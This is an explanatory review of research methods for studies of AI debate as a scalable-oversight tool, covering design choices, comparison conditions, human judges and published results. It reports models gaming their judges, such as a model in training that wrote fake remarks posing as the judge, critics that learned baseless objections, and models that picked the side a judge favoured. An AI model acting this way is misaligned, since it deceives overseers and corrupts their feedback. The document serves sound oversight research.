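# Research methods for empirical studies of AI debate and argumentation

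## What a study of AI debate is and what it compares

In studies of AI debate, language models argue over a question, with each other or with people, and researchers measure what the arguing changes. Sometimes they measure accuracy, meaning how often a judge who has followed the argument picks the right answer, and sometimes they measure opinion. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and experiments with written arguments followed from 2022. The published results conflict. Differences in what the judge could see and what the researchers compared the debate with explain much, but not all, of the conflict.

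### Models, prompts and sampling

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the size of this vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

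The prompt is the text a researcher gives the model to continue. It contains instructions, the question and, in a debate, whatever the other side has written so far. The model receives no other information about the debate. The two debaters are often the same model run on two prompts, one with instructions to argue for answer A and the other for answer B.

Sampling means picking the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature, raises *e* to each result, and scales the outcomes so that they sum to one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the raw scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.66,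 0.24 and 0.10. The probability of "cat" rises to 0.86 at temperature 0.5 (the paper gives roughly 0.90, but its scores work out to 0.86) and falls to 0.50 at temperature 2.

The same prompt can produce different text on different runs, and one early difference can change everything after it. Fixing the random numbers does not fully prevent this. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that a company running a model for many customers at once may group their requests differently from one moment to the next, and this alone can shift the probabilities slightly. A single debate is therefore one sample from the many that the same two prompts could have produced.

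### Three kinds of study that share a name

In a *judged debate*, two debaters argue for or against an answer before a judge, either a person or a model, who then gives a verdict. The researchers already know the correct answer, the *ground truth*, and score the verdicts against it. They want to know whether the judge is right more often after a debate than in another *condition*, a version of the experiment that differs in a stated way. Two common conditions are *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, and *direct answering*, in which the judge decides without hearing any argument.

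A *group debate* (often called "multi-agent debate") usually has no judge. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise, and researchers test whether this produces a better final answer than one model alone. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of adding up the gems in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model answered 225 and another 595. After reading the other's working, the first copy changed its answer to 560 and then to the correct 595. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67% for a single copy to 82%. A later study, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), tested 23 small models and found that group debate beat a single answer by only 3.3 percentage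 points on school mathematics. Debate had no advantage over taking the majority of nine independent answers from each model with the same computing budget.

The remaining kind is the persuasion study, in which a model argues with a person and the outcome is how far that person's view moves. In an early trial, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had participants debate a live opponent, either another person or a model. Some opponents had access to personal details about the participant and others did not. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. Elite competitive debaters moved ratings 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and AI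 systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

If a model convinces someone of a false answer, that counts as successful persuasion in a persuasion study but as an error in a judged debate. Some researchers combine the two designs by asking the judge for an opinion before a judged debate, so that they can see whether the debate changed that opinion and whether the change was towards the truth.

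### Why a supervisor might want to hear both sides

Developers train models partly on ratings from people or other models, which makes highly rated answers more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A rater who does not understand the science cannot give useful feedback on it. Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*.

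Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help the human needs. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge the result by looking at it. In a third group of tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find, so Irving and colleagues suggest having a second AI system point it out. The first system may reply, since the second may be wrong about the flaw. In their game, both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The game is zero-sum, and the judge names the winner.

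In their example, two systems called Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, without comparing every possible destination.

Debate can help a judge settle questions that the judge could not check alone. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one million, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice splits her total into one count for the lower half of the range and one for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that count the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge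 can test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove a more general result. With perfect play, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

In practice, debaters play imperfectly and judges are not algorithms. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. In their own experiment, which used no language, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

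A text-based test needs a judge who knows less than the debaters, and questions with known answers so that the verdicts can be scored. Studies usually use a reading test. The debaters stand in for experts because they have read a story of several thousand words, which the judge has not read or has seen only briefly.

### Early results, 2022 to 2024

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions from QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw passages the writers had picked out, and some saw the story, the passages and the arguments. The passages helped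 the workers, but adding the arguments didn't help them any further.

The problem may have been that the arguments did not respond to each other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and gave a smaller, better-qualified group of judges up to five minutes per judgment, but these changes made no reliable difference.

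Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from judges, who saw only short extracts that the debaters chose to quote. The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. Judges reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a lone expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the people arguing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story but used models as debaters, selecting the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments. Both human and model judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

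| Study | What the judge saw besides the arguments | Debate | Consultancy | No arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Quoted passages, and the story for up to five minutes | 72% | not run | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quoted passages | 84% | 74% | not run |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Quoted passages | 78% | 80% | not run |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quoted passages | 88% | 78% | 60% |
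| Khan and colleagues, model judges | Quoted passages | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The last column hides a difference. The 75% comes from people who had the story in front of them and the key passages picked out. The 60% comes from people who had a question, two answers and nothing else. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues the judge could get the evidence only through the debaters, so whatever good the quotations did counted as a benefit of debate. Parrish and colleagues gave the quotations to both groups and measured what argument added on top. Both are reasonable things to measure, but they are different quantities, and "debate helps" and "debate does not help" can both be true of them. (The studies also differ in who wrote the arguments and who judged them, so access to the story need not explain the whole gap.)

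Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then varied the task and used models as both debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy across nine tasks, but whether it beat direct answering depended on the task and the judge. Debate helped every judge except the weakest when the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as those in mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was also the debater model, got worse.

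Work since then has mostly tried to find out when debate helps if nothing is hidden from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate beat consultancy in three pairs, those where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. People may also make better use of a debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a rise from 41.3% to 57.6% for human judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, moved from testing debate to training with it. A model trained against a critic learned less readily to fool its judge than one trained alone, provided the researchers capped the critic's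 word count.

### One debate, from question to published number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether debate helps a small model answer physics questions. One question reads: an ice cube floats in a glass of water that is full to the brim; does the glass overflow when the ice melts? The ground truth is no, because the cube pushes aside its own weight of water and the meltwater fills exactly that space. (The experiment and its numbers are invented.)

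She begins with 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used for each of their tasks in 2024, and gives each question two possible answers. For the ice cube question, the wrong answer can only be "yes". When a question has several wrong options, she has to pick one. Kenton and colleagues drew it at random, while Khan and colleagues used the most tempting one, which is easier for the debater on the wrong side to defend.

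Next, she chooses copies of a strong model as the two debaters and a weaker model as the judge, and she hides nothing from the judge. She assigns the sides herself rather than letting one debater choose. In each of three rounds, each debater writes at most 150 words. Both write at the same time, so neither can answer the other until the next round. She also writes the prompts and sets the temperature.

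One side argues that a full glass will overflow when its ice melts, because melting adds water. The other argues that it won't, because the floating ice already displaces that much water. The complete turn-by-turn record of what they wrote, called the *transcript*, goes into the judge's prompt. Model judges can favour an answer because it appears first or second, so the researcher randomises the order. Khan and colleagues had their model judges read each debate twice, once in each order, which doubles the number of judge readings. She asks the judge to choose an answer rather than give a probability. The judge picks "no", and she records one correct verdict.

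The judge answers 96 of the 128 questions correctly after a debate, or 75%. In direct answering, the same judge gets 88 right, or 68.75%. Each question gets two consultancy sessions, with the consultant arguing for a different answer in each, and the judge is right in 160 of the 256 sessions, or 62.5%. The judge's accuracy with debate is 6.25 percentage points higher than with direct answering and 12.5 points higher than with consultancy.

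She must also decide how to count eight debates in which the judge rambled and never named an answer. Counting them as wrong gives the 75%. If she drops them, the judge is right in 96 of 120 debates, or 80%, and both advantages grow by five points. From the same transcripts, she can therefore publish a gain as small as 6.25 points or as large as 17.5 without misreporting a verdict. The smallest gain is a difference of eight questions, and because the debaters sample their words, a second run with the same prompts would probably not give 96 correct verdicts again.

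## Designing the debate and its comparison conditions

The rules a researcher sets before a debate begins can favour one debater, one answer or one condition. These rules determine who argues for which answer, who writes when and how much each writes. In the invented physics study, they influenced debate's lead over the other conditions.

### Who argues for which answer

If the researcher assigns the answers, the judge always hears a case for both, and a judge who guesses is right half the time. But one debater has to defend an answer it might never have given. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether this affects how persuasive debaters are. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models and kept the 145 on which every model gave the same view after rewording. The models then debated these questions before a weaker model,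 and were more persuasive when defending the view they had given earlier. But another model that compared the arguments in pairs preferred those written against the debater's own view. In a test with known answers, a strong model's own view is usually right, so assigning answers probably makes the debater on the wrong side less persuasive and the judge's work easier.

Letting models choose their side removes this handicap but creates another problem, because strong models mostly choose correctly. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) let Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick its side on school mathematics questions, and it picked the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed the model would therefore score above 90% without weighing the arguments. Models may also choose the side they expect the judge to favor. When Carro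 and colleagues described a judge whose leanings conflicted with a model's own view, the models tended to pick the judge's side.

Some designs compromise by giving debaters some choice of side. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues let one debater choose its side and made the other oppose it, and found that the wrong answer convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues went further by having a proposer model write a solution and letting a critic model decide whether to agree. They describe this critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate, so their results may not carry over to debates in which one side has to object.

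A debater may win because its answer is easier to defend or because it argues better than its opponent. To keep either advantage from deciding the result, researchers can have each pair of models debate a question twice, swapping answers for the second debate. Separately, they can show the judge the arguments from each debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues did both in the simultaneous debates of their 2025 study. Their four models formed six pairs, each pair debated each question twice, and the judge read each debate in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question.

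### Who speaks first

In a sequential round, unlike a simultaneous one, the second debater sees what the first has just written. This gives the second debater an extra chance to attack and, at the end, the last word. Carro and colleagues tested both formats and found that the sequential one significantly favoured the second debater. Showing the judge the arguments in the opposite order does not correct this bias, because a reply makes no sense before the text it replies to. The researcher has to run the debate again with the other debater going first.

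Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. But they used only 100 school mathematics questions, and a judge can check the arithmetic no matter who spoke last.

In group debates, turn order can change what the models conclude. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated each post for up to four rounds, stopping once they agreed on one of five verdicts about who was to blame.

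When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered simultaneously, they agreed immediately on 66% of the posts. Over the whole debate, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 3% of posts and Claude on 28%, so GPT-4.1 seemed hard to persuade. That impression did not hold when the models took turns. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude went first and GPT-4.1 read its verdict before answering, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

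Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate two tendencies, keeping one's own earlier verdict and following what others have just said. If GPT-4.1 had given a verdict in the previous round, the odds that it would give the same one again were 8.3 times higher. Each model that had already given a verdict in the current round multiplied the odds of GPT-4.1 choosing it by 9.2, enough to turn an even chance into 90%. The corresponding figure was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, practically no effect, for Claude. GPT-4.1 was thus the most likely of the three to follow the others when models took turns, even though it was the most likely to keep its own verdict under the other protocol. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether taking turns makes verdicts worse. They also ran each experiment only once.

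A researcher who has to use sequential turns can vary the speaking order and measure its effect. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democrat agent debated in all six possible orders. Early on, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican opened and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did, but these differences had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. The team then used a single order, with the neutral agent first and the Democrat last. This avoids a partisan opening, but the Democrat always speaks last. Averaging over all six orders would balance the closing position as well, but would take six times as many debates.

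If only one debater is of interest, it's enough to vary that debater's place in the speaking order. *When Order Matters* (2026) put two weak models and one strong one in each group, kept the weak models next to each other, and changed only whether the strong model went before or after them. The models took turns, so only the first answer in each debate was independent of the others.

### Rounds, word limits, questions and sources

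An extra round lets a debater answer an objection, but it also gives the judge more text to be swayed by. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant effect of running four turns instead of two. They add that debate theory predicts a benefit from long debates only on harder problems than the ones they tested. The effect of an extra round also depends on the strength of the judge. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues found that adding a rebuttal after the solution and critique didn't help when the judge could reason at length before deciding. When they switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to under fifty words, the rebuttal did help, and the model in training came close to the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and no rebuttal.

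Word limits counter judges' tendency to reward length. They also keep human judges attentive, which is why Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words in their 2026 study with people. In training, an experiment can fail without a limit. When Kenton and colleagues set none, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every question. They fixed this by penalising critiques that ran over a limit of 50 to 150 words. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error, and without the explanation the judge will miss it.

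Some studies let the judge ask questions. This should help a judge who knows what to ask, but it also gives a persuasive model more chances to respond. Elasky and colleagues tried judge questions in preliminary runs, saw no significant effect on accuracy and left them out. If a judge may question the consultant but not the debaters, consultancy and debate differ in two ways, and the researcher can't tell which one caused a difference in accuracy.

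Access to sources matters most in reading tests. Unless the judge sees the quoted passages in every condition, researchers will attribute the passages' effect to debate, as in the early studies.

### A ladder of comparison conditions

A judge's accuracy after debate means little without a comparison, and each comparison tests something different. Elasky and colleagues ran a series of conditions, each giving the judge more than the last. The scores below come from one of their model pairs on programming problems, where the judge had to say whether the proposer's program was correct. They are macro-F1 scores, which give correct and incorrect programs equal weight so that a judge can't do well by approving everything.

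| Condition | What the judge works from | What it isolates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The problem alone | How hard the task is for the judge | 65% solved |
| Opening answer only | The problem and the proposer's solution | How well the judge checks a solution unaided | 66.1 |
| Consultancy | The same, plus the proposer's speeches in its defence | The effect of one-sided argument | 69.2 |
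| Opening critique only | The problem, the solution and the critic's first message | The effect of an independent check | 84.6 |
| Full debate | The same, plus later speeches from both | The effect of rebuttals | 83.3 |

When the task is open-ended, such as writing a program, direct answering isn't comparable with the other conditions, because the judge has to write the program itself rather than approve or reject one. The comparison is easier with multiple-choice questions, but any gain over direct answering may still come from seeing a stronger model's answer rather than from the argument.

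The conditions also don't always differ by a single element. Between consultancy and the opening critique, the judge loses the proposer's speeches and gains the critic's message. Comparing the opening critique with the opening answer alone isolates the effect of the critic's first message, which is 18.5 points. The usual headline figure, the difference between full debate and consultancy, is 14 points, but running only those two conditions would not show that the rebuttals contributed nothing to it.

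Elasky and colleagues used two further controls that make the steps easier to interpret. They reused the same solutions in matched conditions, so chance differences between solutions could not favour one condition. They also gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, to check whether debate was winning only because it used more computing. The second consultant made no significant difference with this pair of models, and made the judge worse with a weaker pair.

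### What happens when the consultant has to lie

Suppose a consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of its sessions, as is usual, and the judge sides with it 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael mentions an earlier model judge that believed the consultant about that often. The judge is then right in 90% of the honest sessions and 10% of the dishonest ones, or 50% overall. If the consultant instead chooses its answer, and chooses correctly 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises to 82%, even though it still sides with the consultant 90% of the time. It accepts a correct answer in 81% of sessions (0.9 × 0.9) and rejects a wrong one in 1% (0.1 × 0.1). A debate that leaves the judge 75% accurate would beat the first consultancy by 25 percentage points and lose to the second by 7.

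Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that when debate beats a consultant assigned a side at random, the result shows only that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Letting the consultant choose its side, which researchers call open consultancy, avoids this problem. But the consultant's score then depends on how honest current models are, and future models may choose differently.

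The *agent score difference* measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. A researcher runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one, and records the probability the judge gives to the defended answer each time. The difference is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge gives 0.8 to the truthful model and 0.6 to the lying one, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge gives 0.9 in both cases, the difference is zero, regardless of how the consultant's side is chosen. In practice, a squared-error score is preferred, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, both answers have a defender, so one transcript serves for both runs and the measure reduces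 to the judge's own score.

In a trial of the benchmark, GPT-4o mini judged five versions of stronger models on 100 school mathematics questions. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other protocol did. Consultancy, in which the judge and consultant talked back and forth, did worse than having the judge read a single argument, and worse than a baseline in which the judge saw no argument and the model scored points for matching the judge's own opinion. The dishonest models had been instructed to lie, so the result depends on how well a model can imitate a dishonest one.

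### When the critic helped and when it didn't

Elasky and colleagues mainly compared debate with open consultancy, in which the consultant is not forced to lie. They hid nothing from the judge. The tasks were 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Two rounds of simultaneous speeches followed the proposer's solution.

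| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
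| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two differences are not. In the three successful pairings, most of the benefit came from a drop in the share of wrong solutions among the judge's approvals, while the judge rejected correct solutions about as rarely as before.

Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps when the critic offers a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better at recognising a correct solution than the judge is when the judge sees only the solution, and it requires the judge to check what the critic writes instead of summarising it. In the three successful pairings, judges who reached the right verdict had nearly always worked through the solution themselves. In the gpt-oss pairing, they did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

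Two programs from the transcripts show the difference. One had to build a tree with a given number of points and a given total. The program accepted totals that no tree can have, and the Qwen3.5-35B judge approved it after seeing only the program and the examples from the problem. After the critic named the true minimum, the judge worked it out again, made up a small test and rejected the program. The other program failed when its input was zero. The critic raised this case, but the gpt-oss-20B judge wrote a table in which a nonexistent line of code made the program handle zero correctly, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

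In the three successful pairings, removing the rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Debates cut off after the critic's first message produced the same verdict as full debates in 94% to 99% of cases.

How large the gain is depends heavily on the judge. Elasky and colleagues had the Qwen3.5-122B transcripts judged again by Qwen3.5-122B itself, and the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the original judge and a simpler prompt it was 7.3, and with both changes it was 1.9, which is not significant. The score after debate hardly moved in any of these versions. What rose was the score after consultancy, because the original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, and this had led the smaller model to reject correct programs. A researcher who tunes the debate prompts and leaves the consultancy prompts rough can produce a gain in the same way without meaning to. (The simpler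 prompt was no cure-all. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts came back in a form the software could not read.)

Five pairings is a small sample, and Elasky and colleagues call their rule a hypothesis. Both parts of the condition held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either part alone would be enough. The two null results don't prove that debate has no effect in those pairings, though Elasky and colleagues read them as ruling out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points.

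### Why the same group had found the opposite

In February 2026, three months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had published a report with mostly negative results, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight*. They compared debate with consultancy in 16 conditions, covering two kinds of task, two pairs of models, one or two proposed solutions, and speeches that were either written once or picked as the best of four. Debate did worse in 11 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge only the proposed solutions worked at least as well as showing it any argument.

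Debate harmed the judge's accuracy most when both debaters had proposed wrong solutions. On programming tasks, the judge, GPT-5-nano, could reject both solutions, but it gave the correct verdict in only 11% of these cases after a debate between two copies of GPT-5-mini, compared with 62% after consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that a judge who sees two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

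Several things changed between the two studies, including the tests used to score programs. The February programming tasks came from a partly cleaned version of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that scores a program by running tests on it. When the group reviewed the original set more fully, it found faults in 646 of the problems. One asked for a series of dates with both ends included, which makes ten days for 1 to 10 January, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote ten and the judge approved, but the test failed them, so a correct verdict counted as a mistake. By May the group had moved to other programming problems and blamed the wrong approvals on faulty tests and instructions, whereas in February it had blamed a gullible judge. The new explanation can't account for the puzzles, where the correct answer is an exact grid and debate still trailed consultancy in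 some conditions. With GPT-5 models, one proposer and speeches written once, judges were 72.6% accurate after debate and 78.0% after consultancy.

The May study also changed the debate format, from two competing proposers to one proposer and a critic. In the earlier format, debate had been significantly worse in six of eight comparisons. The May study also used stronger models and scored verdicts with macro-F1 instead of accuracy. One judge, Qwen3-4B, appears in both studies, and in May it was in one of the two pairings that gained nothing, so the studies agree where they overlap. Because the group changed the tasks, format, models and score together, the studies can't show how much each change contributed to the better result.

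### Making and checking a capability gap

The easiest way to give the debaters an advantage over the judge is to hide a text from it, as in the reading tests. Other studies use a smaller or older model as the judge, cut short its reasoning, or give only the debaters a tool. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, for example, gave some debaters a calculator that the judge did not have.

A model's general reputation is weak evidence that it outperforms the judge on a particular task. Carro and colleagues relied on public rankings, which may have been their only option because their questions had no correct answers. When correct answers exist, researchers can have the judge attempt the questions alone. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2026, and their judge solved 66.7% of the held-out mathematics problems. The model they were training started slightly below that level, passed it early in training and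 reached about 75%.

The critic also needs to be better than the judge at telling whether a given solution is correct, or it has little to offer the judge. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, gpt-oss-120B solved more problems than gpt-oss-20B but was no better at telling whether a solution was correct, and debate did not help. A better test than comparing solve rates is to show the critic and the judge the same solutions, ask each separately which are correct, and compare their scores.

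The gap between two models may also poorly imitate the gap between a person and a far more capable system. In all five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge came from the same company as the debaters, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters shared similar designs and training data. Such models may have the same blind spots.

### What untrained debaters cannot show

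Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. An experiment with untrained debaters shows how models argue when told to, before they have learned what wins debates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading comprehension questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and were the first to show that such training can make a judge more accurate. The training experiments of 2026 test whether the trained model itself gives better answers.

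Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini model in two roles. As Alice it solved a mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticised her solution. A weaker judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The reward did not depend on the correct answers, so the researchers could use them to check whether it stopped matching correctness. The finished model would answer without any debate, so only Alice's first solution matters in the end.

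In the comparison condition, Alice trained alone against the same judge. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of her solutions contained remarks she had written as if they came from the judge or Bob. When she trained with Bob, she did not pick up this habit, and her accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training on correct answers. The two-point difference in peak accuracy is small. Avoiding the later decline matters more, because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

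Training also overrode instructions. Some versions of Bob began with a prompt to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. These versions often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when they behaved the same as versions prompted to attack. An experiment with untrained critics can't show this effect, because they still follow their prompts.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the same year with a less encouraging result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model in training became more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues think the task was too easy because the starting model could already solve most of the problems. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. But the critic also came to dominate in Kenton and colleagues'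 own runs without a word limit, so the two results are more similar than they seem.

*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, tests a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, the group samples 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scores every combination. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from, say, ten imitates a model trained to score well with the judge. On programming problems, choosing from more samples using the judge alone made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic stopped the decline in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Debate also outperformed a single model given the same number of reasoning tokens on programming and puzzles, but not on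 proofs.

The two teams disagree about whether the critic has to improve as well. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from selecting the critic's best objections over using an ordinary prompted critic. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training Alice against a critic that never changed was no better than training her with no critic at all. How strongly each team optimized Alice may explain the difference. Picking the best of ten or twenty samples only selects from what the model would have written anyway, while rewarding it over thousands of attempts can teach it a trick, such as posing as the judge, that would hardly ever appear in 50 samples.

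## Using people as judges and participants

Debate can only help people supervise AI if people judge debates well, and results from model judges are weak evidence that people do. But human judges skim and get tired, may already have an opinion about the question, and may still believe a false argument after the study ends.

### Recruitment, pay and assignment

Many researchers recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and add their own eligibility rules. Carro and colleagues (2026) accepted only native English speakers with a 95% approval rate on the site. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, wanted judges with firm views on COVID-19, so they surveyed 650 people and kept 68. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the rest believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.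 Strict rules like these make the experiment possible but limit how far the results apply to other people.

An hourly wage gives judges little reason to read closely, so researchers can add a bonus for correct verdicts. If judges report a probability, the bonus formula affects whether they report it honestly. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of one of two answers, and the bonus is £1 times the probability she gave to the correct answer. She earns 58p on average by reporting 70%, but 70p by claiming to be certain. A squared-error formula removes this incentive to exaggerate. It subtracts the probability she gave to the correct answer from one, squares the result, and takes that fraction off a £1 bonus. She then earns 79p on average by reporting 70%, but still 70p by claiming certainty. Persuasion studies can't use accuracy bonuses, because opinions have no correct answer.

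Pay should also be the same in every condition. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate, partly because they revised their estimates of how long the tasks took. Better-paid judges may read more carefully, and this would look like a benefit of debate.

Random assignment means that only chance makes the groups differ at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues had each participant rate a policy before the software randomly picked an AI or a human partner. Carro and colleagues call their design a factorial experiment with five protocols, but they describe random assignment only to subtopics. The people who judged debates may therefore have differed from those who judged consultancies.

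In one study, each person judged a single debate, so that no earlier debate could influence the verdict. In Rahman and colleagues' study, 68 judges completed 896 sessions of about 11 minutes each. Reusing judges reduces the number of people to recruit, but a judge who catches one false argument may be more suspicious in later sessions. Verdicts from the same person also tend to resemble each other, so 896 sessions from 68 people contain less information than one session from each of 896 people would.

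### Attention checks and exclusions

Under Carro and colleagues' limit of 100 words a turn, a three-round debate could run to 600 words. An adult reading at a typical 240 words a minute would need two and a half minutes to read it. Someone who gives a verdict after 40 seconds would have had to read at 900 words a minute. A researcher can set a minimum time in advance and add a comprehension question, which should be about something neither side disputes, because a question about a disputed point could hint at the answer. Carro and colleagues asked such a question between the debate and the final verdict.

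Excluding people who fail an attention check can make equally effective protocols appear to differ. Suppose 100 people judge debates and 100 judge consultancies. In each group, 70 attentive people are right 60% of the time and 30 inattentive people guess, with a 50% chance of being right, so accuracy is 57% in both. If debates are harder to follow, all 30 inattentive debate judges might fail the check, while only 10 of the 30 inattentive consultancy judges do. Accuracy among the remaining judges is then 60% for debate and 58% for consultancy.

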